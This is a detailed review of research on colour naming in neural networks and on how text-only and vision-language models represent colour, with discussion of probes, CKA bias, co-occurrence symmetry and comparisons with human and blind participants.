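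Combining them also made the systems more human-like. When Carlsson and colleagues started some chains from the 302 artificial vocabularies that were efficient but unlike any surveyed language, the average difference from the closest surveyed language fell from 0.38 to 0.25. With three words, most chains ended close to real three-term languages, which the efficiency theory alone predicts incorrectly. However, 7% of the four-word systems had separate words for green and blue but no clear word for dark colors, a combination absent from the survey.

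These results may help explain why Llama, Gemma and Qwen ended up with simple systems. Their chains also involved learning without communication, which pushed the small networks toward simplicity. But people and Gemini kept more detailed systems under the same conditions, so the lack of communication can't be the whole explanation. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest adding communication to the model chains as a next step.

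The small networks started without words, but their inputs were CIELAB coordinates, which approximate human color perception. Colors also appeared in training as often as Zaslavsky and colleagues had estimated from human naming data. The experiment therefore shows that human-like categories can develop without human words if the learners have roughly human color distances and an estimate of which colors people talk about.

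Other networks have developed efficient color-naming systems through communication alone. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) found that networks playing a color-discrimination game closely matched human languages in accuracy and complexity. The match depended on the networks communicating with discrete symbols, as people do with words. However, according to Carlsson and colleagues, the resulting categories didn't always resemble human ones.

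### Categories without gaps

One difference between human color categories and those of some networks is convexity. A category is convex if any color lying between two of its members also belongs to it. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik recommend measuring such properties by degree, which shows how far an exception departs from the rule. For a color word w, the degree of convexity is

(number of chips called w) / (number of chips in the convex hull of w)

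The convex hull is the smallest convex region of CIELAB that contains all the chips called w. If a word applies to 20 chips but its hull contains 25, its score is 0.8.

Some researchers have proposed that human categories are convex because convex categories are easier to learn. To test whether this could explain human color systems, Carlsson and colleagues divided the chips into vertical stripes based on hue alone, so each category ran from very light to very dark. The stripes were slightly more convex than the human systems and no harder for a network to learn, but they were not especially efficient and no language uses them. So convexity isn't enough to make a color system human-like, though it may be necessary.

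Communication can also make color categories less convex. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2025), a speaker network and a listener network first learned English color names from about 12,400 examples of people playing a game. The networks then played the game themselves, with the speaker naming one of three colors and the listener trying to find it. They communicated well, but many of their words came to cover scattered patches of color. Two networks that always play together can succeed with a strange meaning for "green" as long as they share it.

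Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) tried two remedies in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*. They had the speaker play with up to 30 listeners in turn, which makes private meanings harder to establish. They also repeated the examples of rare words during the first stage until each word had at least 100 or 200 examples. In the table, drift is the average CIELAB distance between the center of a network's category and the center of the human category with the same name.

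| Training | Convexity | Words used | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| English names only | 0.60 | 13.6 | 10.3 |
| then games with one listener | 0.24 | 31.8 | 39.7 |
| the same, rare words repeated to 200 | 0.20 | 42.6 | 27.1 |
| games with 30 listeners | 0.31 | 21.7 | 49.2 |
| the same, rare words repeated to 100 | 0.37 | 29.7 | 37.7 |
| People | 0.32 | 49.0 | |

The human score of 0.32, which looks low for a supposedly universal property, can't be compared with the scores of the surveyed languages for two reasons. People in this game adapted their words to the other colors on display, so the regions covered by different words overlap. For example, they might call a color "green" next to a blue and a gray, but "sage" next to two other greens. The average also gives rare words as much weight as common ones.

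More listeners made the categories more convex. Zhang and colleagues consider the best overall balance to be 30 listeners with rare words repeated to 100, but the best choice depends on which measure matters most. Thirty listeners without the repetition came closest to the human convexity score, while one listener with rare words repeated to 200 came closer to people in vocabulary size and had less drift. Drift was at least 27 CIELAB units in every condition with games, so even the more convex categories were often centered on the wrong colors.

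## How are colors arranged inside models trained only on text?

Language models trained only on text contain a lot of information about color, but the distances between their internal vectors for colors match human color space only loosely. Given a model's vector for a phrase such as "dark green", a simple formula can usually classify the color as warm or cool. But phrases for similar-looking colors don't reliably have similar vectors. The match with human color space is closest near a model's input and weakens toward its output. Much of this match may come from words that the phrases share, such as "green", rather than from anything the model computes.

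### Linear probes

A linear probe is a formula that predicts something about the input from the activations at one layer. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on some of the colors and check the predictions on the rest. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) used linear probes to measure how well a straight boundary separates categories at each layer, without changing the model.

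A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can include leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access. A probe more complex than a weighted sum may also work out features that the network doesn't use, a risk that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses.

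A probe also uses only the information in the vector that is relevant to the one property it was trained to predict. In this invented example, each color word has a vector of two numbers.

| Word | Warm (1) or cool (−1) | Short (3) or long (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 3 |
| orange | 1 | −3 |
| blue | −1 | 3 |
| turquoise | −1 | −3 |

A probe that uses only the first number in each vector sorts the colors perfectly. Yet the vector for "red" is 2 units from "blue" and 6 units from "orange", because the distances depend mostly on word length.

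### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities instead. It starts from two tables, K and L, which give the similarity of every pair of items in each system. After subtracting the row and column averages, it multiplies the tables cell by cell:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

A score of 1 means that the two patterns are the same apart from scale. In the simplest version, linear CKA, the similarity of two items is the dot product of their vectors (multiply matching numbers and add the results). If the reference is warmth alone, the vectors in the table score 0.11. If the values for word length were 1 and −1 instead of 3 and −3, the vectors would score 0.71. The probe would be perfect in both cases.

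Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. Rotating all the vectors together or enlarging them by the same factor doesn't change the CKA score, but stretching them in one direction does. They wanted this because a measure unaffected by all such stretching couldn't distinguish between representations with at least as many numbers per vector as there are items. Language models have thousands of numbers per vector, and color studies often have only a few hundred colors. For the same reason, a probe's success on the colors used to fit it means very little.

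*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several common similarity measures, including CKA, amount to comparing what linear probes can read out, averaged over many possible questions. A model can therefore do very well on one question about color and still have a low similarity score overall.

### Eighteen color words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for the structure of color space in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, older models that learn by restoring missing words or spotting replaced ones. For the human comparison, the researchers took the 18 color words used at least 100 times in Lindsey and Brown's American English naming data and placed each at the average CIELAB position of the color chips people gave that name.

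The researchers extracted a vector for each word in three ways: from the word alone, from random web sentences containing it, and from 366 template sentences such as "the skirt is red", which used the same objects for every color. They then applied RSA using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that usually gives lower values than an ordinary correlation.

| Source of the word vectors | Best layer | Average over layers |
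|---|---|---|
| BERT, word alone | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| BERT, template sentences | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| ELECTRA, template sentences | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| fastText | 0.23 | |
| counts of neighboring words | 0.11–0.17 | |

The match with CIELAB is real but weak. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colors, and it was higher in larger versions of BERT. The table only partly supports Abdou and colleagues' conclusion that large language models capture color space markedly better than simple word statistics do. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, about the same as the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA and higher than those models' averages. Picking the best of 24 layers also makes a high score by luck more likely.

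The researchers also trained a probe to predict the CIELAB coordinates of all 330 chips. They scored it by the share of variance it explained, minus the share it explained on shuffled colors. BERT and ELECTRA reached 0.74 to 0.78 at their best layers, compared with 0.72 for fastText and 0.70 to 0.72 for the word counts.

These high scores probably show little about the models. To get a vector for a chip, the researchers averaged the vectors of the names people had given it, so a chip that 60% called green and 40% called blue was 0.6 "green" plus 0.4 "blue". The input to the probe already contained the human naming data. The probe only had to learn one position in CIELAB for each word and mix those positions in the same proportions, which should work well even if the 18 word vectors were random. This would explain why such different methods got nearly the same score.

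In both tests, warm colors such as yellow, orange and red matched CIELAB better than greens and blues did. Abdou and colleagues suggest this is related to evidence that people communicate warm colors more efficiently, perhaps because objects that matter to them are more often warm-colored. The probe result has a simpler explanation. "Green" and "blue" each cover many chips, so knowing that everyone calls a chip green does little to narrow down its position. This problem doesn't affect the RSA scores, which were also higher on average for warm colors.

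Color words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched color space less well than those that describe a wide range of nouns.

### Unusual color names

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, tested harder color names than plain words like "red". They used 953,522 English names invented by visitors to a website, such as "mysterious skyscape" and "red pine brown". They took vectors for these names from BERT, RoBERTa and T5 and again trained a probe to predict each color's coordinates. Because each vector came from the name itself, the test avoids the problem with averaged chips.

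The match was generally low, and it fell as the names became more subjective. FastText was again competitive. However, there were no human scores for comparison. A person who read "mysterious skyscape" couldn't recover the exact color either, so the low scores could be due to the names rather than the models.

The models did much better at comparing two names. The researchers gave them several examples of the form "one name is darker than another", then hid the comparative in a new pair and asked for the missing word. The models usually ranked the right answer at or near the top of 81 comparatives, even for subjective names. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models have learned relations among colors from language but can't translate them into coordinates. Alternatively, a few common answers such as "darker" and "lighter" may often be right, in which case a model could score well without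 knowing much about either color.

Many invented names refer to objects, and other evidence suggests that models are weak on the colors of objects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used vectors from a language model to predict which objects people would judge to be alike. The predictions were right 52% of the time, against a human ceiling of 68%. They failed most often when people had relied on color. The seven features with the highest failure rates were yellow, green, black, red, orange, sand-colored and white.

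### Newer models, layer by layer

In October 2026, the same three researchers published a study of newer models, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. It covers five text-only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and one vision-language model, PaliGemma2. The study uses three datasets: 8,521 plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green"; 21,364 user-made names in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night"; and 122 Munsell chips.

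For each description, the researchers averaged the vectors of all its tokens at every layer, including "layer 0", the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before any processing. They turned the distance d between each pair of averaged vectors into a similarity, exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ set to the median distance. Two colors at the median distance get a similarity of 0.61, and two colors twice as far apart get 0.14. They did the same with CIELAB distances and compared the two sets of similarities using CKA.

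On the English descriptions, the scores peaked at about 0.2 and fell about 80% by the last layer. The Munsell chips scored higher and kept more of their structure. But CKA tends to be higher in small samples, so the researchers also drew five random sets of 122 English descriptions. The table below gives the average scores for these sets and shows how closely the similarity patterns in different languages agreed, measured by CKA on the same colors.

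| Model | CIELAB: peak | CIELAB: last layer | Peak layer | Languages: layer 0 | Languages: halfway | Languages: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 4.4 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
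| PaliGemma2-3B | | | | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

With equal sample sizes, most of the Munsell chips' advantage disappeared, but the fall toward the last layer remained.

English descriptions that contained a basic color term, such as "bright red", had peak scores of 0.31 to 0.41, about four times as high as those without one, such as "dull teal" (0.07 to 0.10). In the 2023 study, a color word hardly changed the probe's score (0.40 with one, 0.38 without). The datasets and models differ, but this contrast is what one would expect if color words affect the distances between vectors more than they affect what a probe can read out.

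### A window or a decline?

The researchers describe a "perceptual window" in the early to middle layers, where the models' arrangement of colors briefly resembles CIELAB, but their table suggests that the resemblance declines from the start. It peaks at layer 0 in three of the five models and at layer 1 in a fourth. The fifth, Gemma-2-9B, has an average peak layer of 4.4, but that average is unreliable because the peak layer varied widely from one random set to another.

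At layer 0 the model hasn't processed anything, so the vector for "dark green" is the average of the fixed vectors for its tokens, the same as for "green dark". Two descriptions containing "green" share part of that average, so they have similar vectors, and they usually describe similar colors. A simple count of shared words might therefore match CIELAB about as well as layer 0 does. The study doesn't include this comparison, which would also show how much the fixed vectors contribute beyond shared words, for example by placing "orange" nearer to "red" than to "blue".

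Singh and Chopra found better evidence of such a window of layers by using hex codes instead of descriptions. They took the vector of the last token in prompts such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A" and compared the distances between these vectors with human similarity ratings. In four text-only models, the match rose over the first layers, peaked in the early-middle ones and then fell. In one of them, Qwen-3-4B, it recovered briefly in the deeper layers before falling again. At the layer where the match peaked in Llama-3-8B, a two-dimensional map of the model's vectors formed a color wheel.

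This rise can't come from shared words. The last token of a hex code is only a fragment of it, so a model has to combine several tokens before it can represent the color. The two studies are therefore consistent, because a model starts with some color information when given a color word but has to compute it when given a hex code. In both cases the match weakens toward the output, where the model is choosing its next token and information about how similar colors look is less useful.

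Which layer gives the best predictions depends on the method. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used probes on ten models to predict 58 properties of words, including how strongly people associate them with the senses. Predictions were better and varied less across layers when the words appeared in sentences than when they appeared alone. Changing how the representations were extracted shifted the results about as much as changing the model did. But the last layer was never the best, so the decline in the final layers is more credible than any particular peak.

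### Reading out warm and cool

The 2026 study also trained probes on six tasks. Its best-known result is for telling warm colors from cool ones, where the probe reached 96.7% accuracy for Mistral at layer 6. Accuracy was 95.0% for Llama at layer 4 and 90.8% for Qwen at layer 2. Guessing would give 50%.

Accuracy can be this high with a CKA of about 0.2 because the vectors can contain a clear signal for warm and cool while the distances between them depend mostly on other things, as in the word length example. The task is also fairly easy, since 62% of the English descriptions contain a basic color term. A probe can get most of those right by learning that "red" is warm and "blue" is cool.

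The researchers also argue that a layer's alignment with CIELAB predicts how well it does on color tasks. They say that Mistral's accuracy and alignment both peak at layer 6, but their tables put its highest alignment at layer 0. Llama's and Qwen's probes also peak a few layers after their CKA scores do.

The main statistical evidence is a correlation of 0.70 across Llama's layers between CKA and accuracy on the user-made names (p = 0.035). That p-value implies that the correlation used only about nine layers. It is also one of 120 correlations, of which 15 (12.5%) were significant. About six would be significant by chance, so there may be some relationship, but the 15 are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent, because neighboring layers resemble each other and the four alignment measures overlap. The average size of the correlations was 0.38. If all of them used nine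 layers, correlations between unrelated numbers would average about 0.29 in size.

### Small samples and short phrases

CKA scores can be high even for random data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that uncorrected CKA rises when vectors have many more numbers than there are items. They cite an approximation for linear CKA between two unrelated random tables:

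CKA ≈ pq / √((p² + (n+1)p)(q² + (n+1)q))

where n is the number of items, and p and q are the numbers per item in each table. CIELAB has three coordinates, and the largest vectors in the 2026 study have 3,584 numbers. The formula gives 0.02 for the 4,677 English descriptions but 0.15 for a set of 122. The true chance level was probably lower, because real activations vary in far fewer directions than random ones, and the researchers report near-zero scores for shuffled data. But the study uses the uncorrected formula, and the effect shows in its results. When the sample shrank from up to 1,000 descriptions to 122, every model's last-layer score rose by 0.05 to 0.07.

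This matters more for the comparison between languages, where both tables come from long vectors. For 160 colors, the formula gives a chance level of 0.96. The observed scores are far below that, so the formula overstates the chance level here too. Still, an agreement of 0.6 between languages and an alignment of 0.2 with CIELAB are not on the same scale, and the study reports no shuffled scores for languages.

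The researchers argue that the scores decline because the last layers compress their vectors and lose the finer distinctions. They found that both kinds of score correlate closely with effective rank, a measure of how many directions the vectors spread over. But the same bias could produce some of this correlation, because chance-level CKA also rises with the number of directions. The correlation was highest on average for the smallest dataset, the Munsell chips, which is consistent with such a bias.

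Averaging over short phrases may cause another problem. Many models add a marker at the start of every text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that in models including Llama 3 and Gemma, the marker's vector grows within the first few layers, often to a thousand times its normal size or more. A description like "dark green" has only a few tokens, so an average that includes the marker would be almost the same for every color. The 2026 paper mentions leaving out padding (filler tokens) but not this marker.

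If the averages did include the marker, alignment could drop soon after layer 0 even though the color information was still there. Probe results would barely change, because a weighted sum can still separate the colors after the same vector is added to all of them. That would fit the finding that probes peak later than CKA. It might also explain why Gemma-2-9B's agreement between languages falls from 0.62 to 0.13 halfway through the model and then recovers to 0.47. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the marker dominates the middle layers and shrinks again near the end.

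Using only the last token might not solve this. The researchers consider that method unstable because its scores peaked at 0.23 to 0.24 for Llama and Qwen but stayed below 0.08 for the two Gemma models and Mistral. The low scores are odd, since the last word of an English description is usually the color word.

### Color language or color perception?

The researchers conclude that text-only models learn a shared geometry of color language, not of color perception. The models' distances between colors resemble CIELAB distances mainly when a description contains a basic color term, which supports the part of this conclusion about language.

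The evidence that the models' color vectors lack the geometry of human perception is weaker, partly because the comparison used CIELAB rather than people's judgments. GPT-4's similarity ratings were closer to people's than CIELAB was, so a model whose vectors matched human judgments perfectly would still get less than a perfect score on this comparison.

CKA can also be low when the order of the colors is right. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, took vectors for color names from an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns text into vectors for tasks such as search. Reduced to three dimensions, the vectors formed a loop in the order of the color wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. But the loop was bent and stretched, and the researchers had removed pale colors and some outliers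 beforehand. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two representations can have all their distances in the same order and still fail a test based on CKA. The score also depends on the width of the similarity curve. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a narrow curve emphasizes close neighbors over the overall layout. The 2026 color study tried only one width.

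The researchers acknowledge that CKA can change when a network's behavior doesn't. In an extreme case from *Contravariance Theory* (2026), linear CKA approaches zero for networks that compute the same function. The researchers reply that such results compare networks with each other rather than with a fixed reference like CIELAB, and they use their scores only to compare layers. That use is reasonable, but a claim that perceptual grounding is weak depends on how high the scores are, not just on which layer scores highest.

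It is also unclear how much of the shared geometry the models learned. At layer 0, "dark red" and "light red" are similar because they share a word, and so are *rojo oscuro* and *rojo claro* in Spanish. Two tables of shared-word counts, one for each language, would therefore agree to some extent, because both languages group many of the same colors under one word. Agreement is highest at layer 0 in all six models, and there it could largely reflect how people name colors.

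## How can text alone carry information about how colors look?

Text can carry this information because words for similar colors tend to appear near the same other words. "Yellow" and "orange" can both appear near words for fruit, fire and autumn leaves, so a model that only learns which words go together may learn similar vectors for them. Under certain conditions, this process provably arranges words in a circle, like the hues on a color wheel. Researchers have confirmed this prediction for the months of the year, but no one appears to have run the same test on color words.

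### From word counts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words appear close together. For words i and j, Pᵢⱼ is the share of nearby word pairs that consist of those two words, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how common each word is. The researchers combine them into a score:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

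The score is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, rises toward 2 if they appear together more often, and falls toward −2 if less often. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, choose the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors roughly matches their score.

The main result concerns words with evenly spaced positions on a hidden circle. For months, the position is the time of year, and for color words it would be hue. If the score for two words depends only on how far apart they are on the circle, and the word vectors have enough coordinates, then each coordinate varies as a sine or cosine wave around the circle.

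A small invented example shows why. Suppose four color words have these scores:

| | red | yellow | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| yellow | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| blue | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, which makes the table "circulant". The vectors come from the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns that the table only scales when it multiplies them. One such pattern is the cosine of each word's angle on the circle, (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying it by the red row gives 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = 1.2, and the other rows give 0, −1.2 and 0, so the table scales the pattern by 1.2. It also scales the sine pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) by 1.2, the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) by 0.2, and the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) by 2.2.

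Each pattern supplies one coordinate, scaled so that its squares add up to the multiplier. The constant pattern gives every word the same value, so it can't separate them. The other three give these positions:

| | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.77 | 0 | 0.22 |
| yellow | 0 | 0.77 | −0.22 |
| green | −0.77 | 0 | 0.22 |
| blue | 0 | −0.77 | −0.22 |

The first two coordinates place the words on a circle in the order of the color wheel. The third bends the circle slightly into a saddle, and researchers have found the same shape for the months of the year in real models. The full proof extends this calculation to any number of words. It works because shifting a wave around a circle only produces another mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency.

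If the hidden positions lie on a line instead, as years do, the vectors form an open curve. In both cases, a weighted sum of the waves can approximately recover a word's position, which may partly explain why linear probes work so well.

### Taking away the evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The scores for pairs of months depended closely on the time between them, and the months' vectors formed a circle in calendar order. The months also formed a circle in the internal representations of Gemma 2 2B, although the proof covers only word-embedding methods. "May" was out of place among the fixed word vectors because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it was in the right place when the prompt made clear that it meant the month.

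The researchers then removed the direct evidence by setting all 144 month-to-month entries in the table of scores to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months appear together, although they edited the scores rather than the text. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors were close to the original scores.

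Other words still carried the information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". The vectors had 1,000 numbers each for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, so they captured only the broadest patterns in the table, whereas vectors with 25,000 numbers could have reproduced the zeros. The seasons affect so many words that they are one of those broad patterns. In a smaller test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

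If color works the same way, text can convey that orange is close to red without stating it, as long as words like "flame", "rust" and "sunset" appear near both color names.

### From months to hues

The extension to hue is an inference, because Karkada and colleagues tested only months, years and US states. They mention the color wheel as an example of a circle in language models, citing the loop of color names that Modell and colleagues found, and suggest that word statistics could explain it.

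Color words probably fit the assumptions less well than months do. They are not evenly spaced around the hue circle, and several have other meanings, as "May" does. "Orange" is also a fruit, and "rose" is also a flower. Some color words also appear together for reasons unrelated to similarity. "Black" and "white" are at opposite ends of the lightness scale, yet "black and white" is a common phrase. Consistent with this, Abdou and colleagues found that color words that are common in fixed phrases match color space less well.

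Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theorem to other kinds of symmetry. A symmetry is a way of exchanging words that leaves all the scores unchanged, such as moving every month forward by one. The theory uses the symmetry to predict the shape that the vectors will form. The researchers tested it on months, on chords in Bach's chorales, and on stars and constellations, whose vectors should form a sphere. They did not test color words, and they note that many families of words won't have such a symmetry.

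The sky test suggests that the type of text can matter more than the amount. In 17 million tokens of Wikipedia, how often two sky objects appeared together had almost no correlation (0.01) with how close they are in the sky. In four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 tokens, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. Storan and colleagues chose these four from 24 astronomy books because they showed the relationship, so the result doesn't show how common such text is. Still, a small amount of specialized writing, perhaps paint catalogs or design guides, could contribute a lot of information about how colors look.

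Symmetry can't explain all the color information in language models, because GPT-4's similarity ratings share many irregularities with people's that a perfectly symmetrical color wheel doesn't have.

### Kinds of text that mention color

At least four kinds of text could teach a model about color.

| Kind of text | Example | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| color codes in web pages | "dark-green" defined as #006400 | coordinates for a name |
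| descriptions of objects | "the grass was green again" | which colors the same things can have |
| comparisons | "more orange than red" | the order of neighboring colors |
| metaphors | "green with envy" | feelings and ideas linked to a color |

Web pages are the most direct textual source of information about how colors look. Descriptions of objects are less reliable because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow and are more likely to mention that one is green.

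Models can link objects and ideas to much finer shades than basic color terms do. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to rate how strongly it associated each of 70 concepts with each of 71 colors. The concepts ranged from "carrot" and "truck" to "justice" and "beside", and the colors were spread across the CIELAB color space. About 700 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had rated the same pairs by looking at colored squares, and each student rated five concepts. The table shows the correlation between the model's ratings and the students' average ratings, calculated for each concept and then averaged.

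| Model and input | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, hex codes | 0.71 |
| GPT-4, hex codes, average of ten ratings | 0.73 |
| GPT-4V, colored squares | 0.76 |
| GPT-4V, colored squares and hex codes | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3, hex codes | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3-VL, with images | 0.50 |
| Human ceiling | 0.93 |

The results behind the first figure range from 0.08 for one concept to 0.93 for another. GPT-4 did best on concepts that people link to a few particular colors. "Love" is one of these even though it is abstract, while "bird" is not, because birds come in many colors. Once the researchers accounted for this, it made no difference whether a concept was concrete or abstract. People also agreed less with one another about concepts like "bird".

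GPT-4V's ratings were good enough for choosing chart colors. The researchers used them to color bar charts without labels, then asked 93 people to match each of four bars to a concept. The participants were right 81% of the time. An earlier group, who saw colors chosen from human ratings, was right 66% of the time, though the two groups took part years apart.

GPT-4 was also trained on images, so Qwen-3's score of 0.39 is safer evidence of what a model can learn from text alone, although Qwen-3 is small, with 4 billion parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the higher score of its vision-language version, Qwen-3-VL, to the combination of text and images. But Qwen-3-VL was shown the colors during the test, while Qwen-3 received only hex codes, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from training on images.

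As with the similarity ratings, a model could do fairly well on this test by calculating from the hex codes. If it had learned one typical code for "carrot", it could rate nearby codes high and distant ones low.

### People who learn about color from language

People who have been blind from birth learn about color mostly through language. They are an imperfect comparison to a text-only model, because they encounter far less text but have a body, other senses and people to ask.

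Blind people's knowledge of how colors relate can be close to that of sighted people. In *Colour envisioned* (2018), Saysani, Corballis and Corballis asked blind and sighted people to judge the similarity of color words. The two groups' judgments produced similar maps, but the blind participants differed more from one another. Language can therefore convey much of how colors relate, though not equally well to everyone.

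Blind people's knowledge of which things have which colors is weaker. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) found substantial agreement between blind and sighted people about the size, shape and texture of animals, but not about their color. Yet sighted people found color the easiest of these features to put into words, so blind people should have known color best if they learned mainly by remembering statements such as "elephants are gray". The researchers concluded that blind people instead infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is and where it lives, which works better for texture than for color.

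Blind people also understand why things have the colors they do. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to know an object's usual color. But both groups expected two bananas to have the same color and two cars to differ, and they reasoned similarly about invented objects. Testing a person or a model only on the usual colors of objects would miss this understanding.

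A 2025 study in the journal *Cognitive Science*, led by Lisa Aziz-Zadeh, compared how people and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, handled color metaphors such as "green with envy". According to Stanford University (2025), the researchers recruited more than 500 men with normal color vision and over 150 with color blindness. They also tested painters, who work with color every day. Color-blind and color-seeing people made similar associations, but painters were better at interpreting unfamiliar metaphors.

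ChatGPT's associations were consistent, and it usually explained them with culture and emotion. It drew on physical experience less often than people did. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* reports that ChatGPT failed more often when given new metaphors, such as "the meeting made him burgundy", and when asked to reverse an association, as in "the opposite of green".

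Douglas Guilbeault, one of the researchers, concludes that statistical learning goes "surprisingly far" but that bodily experience matters too. The study supports the first claim better than the second. Color-blind people are a weak test of whether vision is necessary, because most see many colors and mainly confuse reds with greens. Painters see more color than other people, but they probably also read and talk about it more. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its failures may not apply to current models.

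### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They expect models trained on text and models trained on images to end up with similar representations because both kinds of data come from the same world.

Their argument also relies on co-occurrence. It considers a world made up of separate events, each of which produces one unique image and one unique sentence. Any two events would then occur together equally often in the images and in the sentences, so a model that learned similarities from these frequencies would learn the same ones from either kind of data.

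In one demonstration, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" counts how often pairs of colors appear near each other in small photographs, then makes a map that puts frequent neighbors close together. This map resembles the arrangement of the same colors in CIELAB, and so does a map made from language models' vectors for color words. Neighboring pixels often belong to the same surface under slightly different light, so it makes sense that similar colors occur together in photographs.

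The demonstration is less convincing for language. Huh and colleagues roughly followed the method of Abdou and colleagues, who had found only a weak match between such vectors and CIELAB. Two maps can look alike even when many of their distances differ.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues more broadly that some of the apparent convergence comes from network size, because common similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when they have nothing more in common. After a correction based on shuffled data, most of the similarity in overall layout disappeared, but the similarity in which items are close neighbors remained. For color, this would mean that a text model and an image model could both place orange next to red and yellow but differ in how far they place red from blue.

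The imaginary world also differs from real color naming because it requires a different sentence for every event, while people use "green" for thousands of distinguishable shades.

### What words leave out

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove a limit on how well any system can recover what a speaker meant from the speaker's words alone. They treat communication as a meaning M, such as a particular shade, an utterance U, and a context C that the speaker and the listener share. If there are N possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one satisfies

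p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(N − 1)

H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, that remains after hearing the words. H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The remaining uncertainty has two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

One part, H(M|U,C), remains even when the listener knows the context. The other, I(M;C|U), is what the context would have cleared up.

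Suppose a speaker has one of four equally likely shades in mind, two greens and two blues, and says "green". The listener still has one bit of uncertainty and can guess the exact shade correctly at most half the time. The formula gives a looser upper bound of 0.81 on the probability of a correct guess. If the speaker and listener can both see that only one of the greens is on the table, that context removes the remaining uncertainty. A system that receives only the word can't use that context, however much text it has learned from.

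Colors form a continuous range, so a second theorem requires only a guess within some tolerance ε. It reduces the task to a finite list by selecting colors at least 2ε apart and choosing the nearest of them.

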